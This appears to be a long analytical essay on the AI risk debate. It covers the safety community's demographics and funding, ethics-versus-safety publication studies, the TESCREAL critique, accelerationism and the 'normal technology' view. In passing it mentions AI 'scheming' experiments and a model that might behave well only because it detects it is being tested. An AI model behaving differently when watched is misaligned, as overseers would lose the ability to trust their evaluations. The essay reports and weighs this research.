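These numbers are rough. The person who made the count found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff from their websites. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that it had about 18 technical staff, rather than the 10 counted, and that many Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical list includes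 Apart Research twice. The policy list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are closer to the AI ethics community, so the total covers people paid to work on AI's dangers in a broad sense, whether or not they share the student's outlook.

For the make-up of the community, the nearest figures come from the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, which also covers people who work on poverty and animal welfare. Of its 2,078 respondents, those who answered each question divided as follows:

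| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Men | 68.8% |
| Women | 26.3% |
| White | 75% |
| Left or centre-left | 70% |
| Centre | 11.9% |
| Libertarian | 7.3% |
| Centre-right or right | 4.5% |

The survey's respondents were 32 years old on average. Among those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one ranked in the top 25. Respondents had first got involved at an average age of nearly 27, and recent joiners at about 28, which suggests that many people join after their undergraduate years. Nobody knows how representative the sample is. Less committed members probably answer less often, and the survey had about 40% fewer respondents than in 2022.

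A group this similar in education and politics could easily share blind spots, though the figures alone are not enough to identify any. Surveys of physicists or judges in many countries would not show much more variety. Still, the figures suggest that newcomers are unlikely to hear objections from people with different educations or politics in everyday conversation with other members.

### Two literatures

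The student's new colleagues will rarely write papers with AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how rarely. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing and the ethics or safety of AI between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper then got a score:

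safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords).

A paper that scores 1 counts as pure safety, and one that scores 0 counts as pure ethics. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way and drew a network of the 4,564 who had written at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same kind. They rarely got a figure that high when they reassigned the labels at random or rewired the links. A small number of people connect the two sides, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7%.

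The separation is real, but the headline number overstates it. Just over half of the authors in the network count as mixed, meaning that each one's papers together contain both kinds of keyword. The random comparisons rule out chance, but specialists in almost any two topics would probably pass the same test, since people write with others who study the same topic. "Safety" here also covers work on the robustness and security of ordinary systems by people who may never think about extinction. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the community's writing appears, so their data can't show how its most inward-looking part behaves.

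### Does insularity harm the work?

Transformer's critique of the AI safety field starts with how researchers publish. The publication and the field share the same main funder, Coefficient Giving. Many safety researchers put their findings straight onto preprint servers or LessWrong, because even the fastest conferences take about three months. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues, some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they did not know how to write a machine learning paper.

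A group that talks mainly to itself develops its own vocabulary and can lose track of what outsiders know. Mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers, is the clearest example. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to this work ignore the established venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

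AI safety has few funders, so a few people's tastes matter a great deal. Coefficient Giving gave more than $205 million to work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. *Math for AI safety* lists four sources of money for newcomers in 2026, and only one, the UK's AI Security Institute, is a government body. People also move between the organisations that build AI, test it and fund work on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a founder and several researchers who came from the leading AI companies, and it has hired former Coefficient staff. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder used to work at OpenAI, later joined the US government's AI standards centre, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient. Each of these people would find it awkward to publish a finding that embarrassed the others, though none of Transformer's sources alleged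 bad faith.

Transformer also quotes researchers who fear that insularity distorts findings as well as careers. They compare experiments on "scheming", in which an AI pursues hidden aims, with attempts some fifty years ago to teach apes language, when eager scientists read too much into the apes' signs. They argue that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect dangerous AI may likewise over-interpret a model's odd behaviour. The critics want stricter experiments because they take the risk seriously. Over-interpreting experiments is one way that membership in the community could bias people's estimates of the danger.

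Insiders reply that universities ignored the problem when the field began. Krueger says most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Federal agencies had little interest in alignment research, so people who wanted to do it turned to the only donors who would pay. Universities also can't afford to train the largest models, and computer science reviewers are so overworked that some have ChatGPT do their reviews.

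Readers who replied to Transformer added that the critique was out of date. One wrote that most MATS scholars do publish at major conferences. Another said that recruiters now look well beyond effective altruism, citing BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that advertises on LinkedIn. A third point was that academia might not do any better in a fair comparison. These claims come from interested parties in a comment section and include no figures, though anyone could check the one about MATS.

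The history explains how the field came to have its own institutions, for which universities are partly to blame. It is a weaker reason for staying apart from universities now that Saphra can call AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and found that the movement aimed to direct the production of knowledge and redraw the boundaries of expert communities. If they are right, the separation is partly a choice. Some of the worst incentives, however, come from the companies. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard there than claims about its downsides. That is the opposite of the bias that critics of the community worry about.

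### How much members agree

The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, which FAR.AI published in 2024, help show whether members of the AI safety community agree with one another, as their standard reading list and small number of funders might suggest. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, so their technical predictions are now mainly of historical interest.

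Seven interviewees at least partly accepted the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others were more concerned about extreme inequality, the decay of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Four thought progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. The interviewer did not raise every topic with all 17 interviewees, so the counts don't add up to 17.

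Interviewees named several mistakes by the AI safety community that its critics would recognise, including insularity, too much abstract theory and too little independent thought. Some thought the community had been wrong to support the leading AI companies, and others thought it had been wrong to campaign for a pause. Everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available, so the range of views in the whole community was probably wider at the pessimistic end.

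A more recent survey, in February 2026, found similar disagreement among 59 people due to attend an invitation-only summit on existential risk. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. They agreed more about what to do, since 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas, asked them to read memos promoting this priority, and then polled them. An organiser replied that attendees had voted up many of the memos themselves, and that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading any. Either way, the episode is a small example of how people who disagree about the underlying risk can form a shared view in a few weeks.

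Members can also be wrong about what the others think. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a survey in which alignment researchers gave their own opinions and guessed the community's. About two-thirds seemed to favour pausing or slowing AI. Most did not think that safety research and work on making AI more capable were mutually exclusive, but they expected their colleagues to think so. A newcomer who defers to the community may therefore adopt an opinion that few of its members hold.

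### A proposal for stricter rules

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes replacing some of this trust with written rules. It argues that safety researchers need stronger evidence than other AI researchers because they have to show that something will not happen. A model that passes 99.9% of tests may still fail disastrously in the remaining 0.1%, and it might behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

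In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five good practices. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. Navaie also describes independent verification as limited in mainstream AI research, so the lack of outside checks may be due less to this community's isolation than to habits it shares with the wider field.

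The proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. A four-level scale would let researchers withhold details that could help an attacker or that a company needs to keep confidential. Following the code would make it easier for outsiders to check claims about a system, but would not certify the system as safe. Navaie concedes that the first group to adopt it would be at a disadvantage while its competitors published faster, and therefore wants institutions to act together. Journals, conferences, funders and laboratories could all apply the scoring system. In a field with so few funders, a handful of them could make the rules a condition of their grants.

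## AI ethics researchers and the charge that AGI is an ideology

AI ethics researchers usually begin with a system already in use and ask whom it has harmed. In 2019 the physician Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were just as ill, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, and the team calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias.

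This case has the features that the AI ethics community cares about most: the harm was already happening, it fell on people whom the health system already served badly, and an identifiable company had sold the product, so there was someone to hold responsible. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites the case and explains that the field looks for the causes of harm in how people build and use a system as well as in the model itself. The hospital algorithm predicted costs quite well, but it was a mistake to treat cost as a measure of need.

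Many in the community also object to AGI as a goal, partly on engineering grounds. In an abstract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that an undefined system like AGI can't undergo standard engineering tests, because those tests need a specific application. Developers can test a speech-recognition program, for example, on the accents of the people who will use it. OpenAI's charter sets a level of performance for AGI without naming a specific application, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*).

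Some prominent safety researchers have similar worries. In the journal *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues urge governments to prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that the inner workings of large language models are unknown and that this causes severe problems for safety and regulation.

The engineering objection has limits, because a company can test a general system for particular uses and forbid the rest, and can look for particular dangers without a complete list of uses. A narrow purpose doesn't make a system safe either, as the hospital algorithm showed. Its narrow purpose did help Obermeyer's team find the fault, because they could compare each patient's score with how ill the patient was.

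Other critics distrust the vocabulary. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. She says John McCarthy and his colleagues wanted a label in the 1950s that would tie together several research problems, appeal to funders and set their work apart from Wiener's cybernetics. She thinks the label still misleads because it suggests that a single technology folds proteins, plays chess and transcribes speech. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that any idea of intelligence involves value judgments, and that if only large companies promote visions of AGI, their power will determine whose values prevail.

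### The TESCREAL paper

In 2024 Gebru and Torres published a much more sweeping criticism in the journal *First Monday*. They argued that a bundle of seven ideologies drives the race to build AGI: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism, the least familiar, combines transhumanism with the hope of settling space and re-engineering the universe. Its modern form comes from Ben Goertzel, who also co-edited an early book on AGI. Torres used to be a longtermist and knew many of these circles from the inside.

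The acronym began as shorthand. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public discussion with Gebru, Torres explains that they kept having to list a person's affiliations before they could make a point. Bostrom, for example, belonged to several of the seven movements, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

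According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres think the seven ideologies share members and descend from eugenics. They also think that the ideologies expect either utopia or apocalypse, that discriminatory attitudes are widespread among them, and that rich supporters give them great influence. The supporters include Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants.

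Of these claims, the overlap of people and money has the best evidence, including the early funding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Gebru points out that Anthropic also received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism, though most of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a rich adherent, rather than from the movement's charities.

It is harder to say how much this money explains. Gebru and Torres put the billionaires' contributions to the bundle at tens of billions of dollars. That is many times the roughly $530 million Justen counted from Coefficient Giving for work on AI risk, so most of it must be pledges, spending on other causes or commercial investment. Investors also want profit. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that this is true of Microsoft and Google but calls the ideology "no less integral" to the race. That is plausible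 for the years around 2010, when DeepMind was looking for its first backers, but less so now that companies with no ties to any of the seven movements have good commercial reasons to compete.

Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric, made an earlier comparison with religion in a 2007 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank founded by Bostrom and James Hughes. He argued that what he called "superlative" technology talk turns God's attributes into engineering goals. Omniscience becomes superintelligence, omnipotence becomes a vastly longer life, and perfect goodness becomes limitless abundance. In a later journal article, he called these hopes pseudo-scientific and contrasted them with established science, public investment and democratic struggles over technology.

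Carrico mainly criticised a way of talking, and Gebru and Torres extended the criticism to a network of people and donors. The comparison with religion describes the hopes well but can't show that they are false. Alchemists wanted to turn one element into another for partly mystical reasons, and physicists later did it.

### Do the seven movements share a creed?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine close to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan grants that the label has some explanatory value. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things from AI research, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

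Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as a creed that everyone in it holds. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Conversely, the transhumanist David Wood writes in *Against Contractionism* that "I'm a T but not an L", meaning that he accepts transhumanism but not longtermism.

Torres recognises a split between "doomers" and accelerationists, but considers it mainly a disagreement about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Torres describes the two sides' visions of the future as "more or less identical" on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). That may be true of what they hope for in a thousand years, but the more important fact for a government deciding what to do this year is that one side wants a halt and the other wants no restraint. The bundle is useful for tracing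 where ideas came from, but it is a poor guide to what any member wants done.

It also leaves out many people who warn of extinction. Turing and Wiener worried about losing control of machines before most of the seven movements existed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to share this worry after long careers in mainstream neural network research. They may have absorbed arguments that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed, but that does not make them members of a movement.

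Brennan and Gebru also disagree about whether longtermism affects people's priorities. Brennan thinks the dispute is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to end humanity within 30 years will put it first, whatever their philosophy. A rough calculation with the 8 billion people now alive shows when this is right:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

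If AI poses a 1% risk of extinction, concern for people alive today is reason enough to act, but if the risk is one in a million, AI would rank below many other causes of death unless people who might be born later also count. Brennan says that those who reorganise their lives around AI believe the risk is closer to the first figure. Gebru remembers someone back from an effective altruism conference telling her, more than ten years ago, that even a minuscule chance of extinction should outweigh everything else. Both accounts can be right, because the argument people use to recruit others may differ from the one that motivates them.

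Brennan also turns the charge of sacrificing living people against Torres, who has called for slowing or halting technological innovation. For most of history, about half of all children died before the age of 15, and now about 4% do. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research but condemns Yudkowsky for accepting that a treaty might need military enforcement, and Brennan can't see how a moratorium would work without the threat of force. These are fair objections to Torres's politics, but they barely address the history of eugenics or Gebru's argument about testing.

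### The descent from eugenics

Gebru first proposed the paper because she was interested in eugenics. She and Torres distinguish two waves of it. In the first, Francis Galton and his followers tried to breed better people by encouraging childbearing among those they considered fit and preventing it among others. The second followed the development of genetic engineering, which made it conceivable to change traits within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place modern transhumanism in the second wave and trace it to the first.

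Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Revisiting first UNESCO director Julian Huxley’s embrace of eugenics* traces Huxley's interest in eugenics to his tutor and friends at Oxford. The theologian Oliver Dürr also writes in the explainer *Transhumanism* that eugenics taints the movement's history.

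The dispute is over how much transhumanism's roots in eugenics matter today. Transhumanists say they want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves, whereas many governments sterilised people by force during the first wave of eugenics. Torres replies that such "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice. But an idea's origin is at best indirect evidence against it. Galton, the founder of eugenics, also pioneered correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect discrimination.

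Gebru and Torres therefore also need to show that the old attitudes persist. They cite leading figures' remarks, a preoccupation with IQ, and approving references to Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence. Torres adds that Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to inspire effective altruism, defended infanticide for some disabled babies in a 1980s book. These examples are good evidence about the people who wrote or praised these things, but they don't establish that the attitudes are "pervasive", because nobody has measured how common they are among the thousands of people involved.

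Eugenics has a weaker link to AGI than to transhumanism. In 1955, more than thirty years before the Extropians organised, McCarthy's group proposed that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Gebru answers that artificial intelligence has always had eugenicist undertones, and mentions McCarthy himself. But people have wanted intelligent machines for many reasons, including curiosity, military advantage and money, and most of these don't depend on ranking human beings.

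### Safety talk and accountability

Gebru and Torres conclude that talk of safety protects the companies, because a business that presents AGI as a danger it is working to contain can call itself a safety organisation while selling unsafe products. They add that treating software as something like a person helps shift blame for harm from the company to the machine. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru, who had just received a Right Livelihood Award, accuses Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. In the introduction to the podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), the journalist Gil Duran asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

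Silva offers more specific evidence from the published frameworks in which leading AI companies set out which dangers would make them add safeguards or stop. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no threshold for racial discrimination, however widespread. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. At NVIDIA, unlawful discrimination on a large scale triggers a review by an ethics committee. The omission elsewhere shows that "safety", in the documents that matter most to the companies, usually excludes the harms that AI ethics researchers study. It doesn't prove that companies ignore discrimination, since they may deal with it in other policies and the law already forbids much of it.

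The charge fits some people much better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that would ruin the companies rather than protect them. Company leaders are a more natural target, although by September 2026 they were asking for federal legislation. Gebru can call that regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets to shape the rules meant to restrain it. Rules that made companies liable for harm to users would count against her view, while rules that exempted them from existing law would support it. Experiments can test the separate question of whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

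Gebru and Torres's remedy is to build well-defined systems for particular purposes. Gebru also wants research funding that doesn't come from corporations or the military. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), she praises Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for reviving languages. People who speak a language can judge whether such a tool works, and its makers are easy to find if it doesn't. If everyone adopted this remedy, it would also remove the danger that Yudkowsky fears. But it would require giving up whatever general systems can do that a collection of narrow ones can't, and Gebru and Yudkowsky would both struggle to stop companies that refused.

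### Whose harms safety papers study

Silva's November 2026 paper tests part of this critique on published research. It starts from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he were humanity itself. If AI safety research inherited this view, its papers should rarely discuss harm to Black people. Silva stated in advance which results would contradict this prediction, then had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts.

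Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook ethics, with 1,213. The two kinds of paper differed greatly:

| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 |

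If safety papers had named Black communities as often as ethics papers did, about 40 would have. Part of the gap exists because the definitions classify most work on social bias as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and also checks how the abstracts describe racial harm, regardless of field. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety.

The figures show that safety researchers leave racial harm to others, but not why they do. Silva concludes that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake. A simpler explanation is specialisation, since someone who studies a model's internal circuits may have no reason to mention any group of people. Silva's data give this some support, because the field's conference papers seldom deal directly with its most publicised fears either. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and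 deception, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. That share is probably too low, because many safety researchers publish elsewhere.

Specialisation is a poor excuse for overlooking harm that safety measures themselves cause. Several papers in the collection found that toxicity filters and alignment training disadvantage minority users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers presented this as an ethical problem, but a filter that mistakes a dialect for abuse also fails as a safety tool.

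### Problems both sides could share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for more problems of this kind. They describe four ways the two communities deal with each other: trying to discredit one another, refusing to engage, sharing conferences while talking past each other, and stating their disagreements openly while working together on particular problems. They call the fourth critical bridging.

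To find such problems, the researchers gathered 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of laboratories and institutes. One researcher labelled the risks and remedies in each abstract. People in both fields worried about systems that nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks, secrecy about training data, malicious use and weak governance.

Ethics and safety researchers often did the same work for different reasons. Ethics researchers study explanations so that people can challenge a decision and hold someone responsible when a system fails, while safety researchers mostly want to prevent the failure. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers have methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning that did not appear in the ethics papers. A joint project on toxicity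 filters, for example, could involve the people affected and also use these monitoring methods.

The wording of safety abstracts has also grown closer to that of ethics abstracts over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may be partly because AI writing tools make everyone's prose similar. Only one person assigned their labels, by reading abstracts, and they left out blog posts, where some of the angriest exchanges take place.

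They did not try to reconcile the two communities' values or examine who funds them, and they suspect that money may divide the two sides more than ideas do. They also concede that confrontation is sometimes better, because a compromise could shield a company from criticism while weakening the rules it has to follow.

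## Accelerationists, sceptics of superintelligence, populists and churches

AI safety and AI ethics researchers disagree about which harms matter most, but both want limits on what companies may build and sell. Accelerationists think the danger comes from such limits. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, quoted in Fortune (2023), states that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been suppressed "a form of murder".

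### Accelerationists

Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) sets out the argument against delaying superintelligent AI. Tens of millions of people have cancer, many millions have Alzheimer's disease, and 700 million live in poverty, and such AI might help nearly all of them. On this view, a safety rule that delays it by a year causes real deaths, while the deaths that regulators hope to prevent are science fiction.

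Fortune asked in reply whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. The second question does more damage, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, as generously to Andreessen as possible, that advanced AI would save every one of them. A year's delay would still save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than

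60,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0075,

or three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone who sees a 10% risk, and thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, should accept the delay. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should not. So accelerationists can't use the cost of delay to get around the argument over how dangerous AI is.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, offers a stranger reason for haste. The movement grew up online in 2022, and its name mocks effective altruism. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos (the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord (2022) start from thermodynamics. They hold that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and disperse energy, and that life arose in this way. They see evolution, intelligence, companies and capitalism as later versions of the same process. In their view, markets try many things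 and keep what works, while regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic society. They conclude that people should let the process run, and speed it up, in keeping with the "will of the universe".

The physics can't support all this. One result they rely on, by Gavin Crooks, compares the chances of a microscopic process running forwards and backwards:

chance forwards ÷ chance backwards = e<sup>(work lost as heat ÷ kT)</sup>

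where T is the temperature and k is a constant. The more energy a process wastes, the less likely it is to reverse, which is why a burnt log never turns back into a fresh one. To claim that the universe favours whatever uses the most energy, they need a further hypothesis, from the physicist Jeremy England, that is still speculative. Even if England is right, his hypothesis describes what tends to happen, not what anyone should want. A reader made this point underneath *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

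Accelerationists also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. They conclude that regulation slows progress by suppressing variety. But fitness in biology only means leaving more descendants, and by that standard an addictive app is very fit. Their sounder argument, which doesn't depend on physics, is that officials know too little to steer an economy. This argument applies less well to extinction, because a civilization can't learn from an error that destroys it. They respond that conscious minds will outcompete "zombie" intelligences, which have no experience. That may reassure people who want conscious minds to exist in the future, but not those who also want to survive.

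Supporters of e/acc, like transhumanists, hope that minds will leave biology behind and spread through space. A sympathetic essay, *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, agrees that minds will eventually have to move to new physical substrates and become "cosmic engineers". Transhumanists usually hope to be among those minds, whereas the founders of e/acc say they have no "particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and call an exclusive focus on transhumanism anthropocentric.

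Andreessen doesn't go that far. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares his manifesto with texts from Yudkowsky's institute and Gebru's, and finds that it assumes growth and free markets eventually benefit everyone, so people are still the intended beneficiaries. Jasmine Sun, the journalist in Qureshi's interview, has met people in the industry who care less about whether people benefit. At one workshop a man told her that his real worry about the world after AGI was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", by which he meant human beings. Sun doesn't think this is a common view inside the AI companies, but she has heard versions of it from influential people. For now, those who hold it would oppose the same regulations as Andreessen, but they would consider it a success if AI painlessly replaced humanity, whereas his vision would have failed.

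Officials more often argue that delay would hand the lead to China. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another venture capitalist who became a Trump White House adviser, have been prominent advocates of this argument. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) lists the policies that followed. Trump removed barriers to AI development in January 2025, promoted data centres and exports that July, and tried to stop states from regulating AI in December. In June 2026 he ordered a 30-day security review for the most powerful models before general release, so even this administration has accepted some delay.

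The race argument assumes that whoever builds the strongest AI first gains a lasting advantage. Narayanan told the podcast Capitalisn't that a Manhattan Project for AGI would be "deeply misguided". A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event gave a reason to doubt the assumption, saying that armies, governments and companies meet a lot of friction when they try to put a model to use. Sacks and Krishnan have an answer to this, since they measure victory largely by how much of the world runs on American chips and models. But winning customers doesn't require skipping safety tests, and a country that loses control of its own AI gains nothing by having built it first. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts, but they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if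 a safe outcome will need a treaty.

Vox also criticises accelerationists for rarely acknowledging how well their principles suit their investments. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls both e/acc and effective altruism a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's usual impulses. That description fits an investor who wants fewer rules better than an effective altruist who wants the industry to stop.

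### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think accelerationists and doomers both make the mistake of treating AI as something like a new species. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), argues that people have seen technologies of this kind before and can learn from how those technologies spread.

The essay separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool. Most advances in generative AI so far belong to the first stage. The essay also divides diffusion into early adoption and a much slower final stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers in July,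 Narayanan (2026) illustrated this final stage with the history of electricity. At first, factory owners only replaced their steam engines with electric power, and they gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that they could send power anywhere on the floor and arrange the building around an assembly line, which also required new ways of training and hiring. Narayanan expects this stage to take decades for AI too, and says it has barely begun even in software.

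Unreliability is one cause of the delay. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might do seven tasks in ten perfectly every time, in which case a company can hand it those seven. Or it might fail at any task three times in ten. A job made up of ten such tasks would then succeed only

0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.028,

or about 3% of the time. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes between these cases. The team measured models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy shot up, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

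If Narayanan is right, safety depends less on what a laboratory builds than on what banks, hospitals and armies let a system do. He thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were perfectly aligned. He says that anyone who accepts such a future and hopes alignment will make it safe is "against safety". He also doubts that superintelligence would leave people behind. Some limits apply to any mind. Chaos, for example, rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead. In most other work, he argues, what limits people is their learning and tools rather than their biology, and AI is a tool they can use. Chess is a discouraging precedent, because a person working with a program could for some years beat the program alone, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from human help.

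The writer Derek Thompson agrees that AI has affected jobs slowly but not that its dangers are normal, according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) had asked whether AI is a normal technology at all. He argued that some of its abilities surprise even its developers and force governments to stop companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a terrorist doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their optimism about misuse rests instead on the claim that society can strengthen its defences faster than attackers improve.

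Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to invest in resilience, which spreads defences across society, and to treat restrictions on AI companies as a last resort. Restrictions on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the best models within months. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy or bans alone. But resilience needs competent governments, and they describe the federal government as sclerotic. If it doesn't act, they expect harsher and less effective measures later.

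AI has advanced faster, at least in mathematics, than Narayanan suggested in his July talk. He said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the leaps of insight behind great scientific discoveries, with possible exceptions in narrow areas. In November Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) discusses AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and problems of similar stature.

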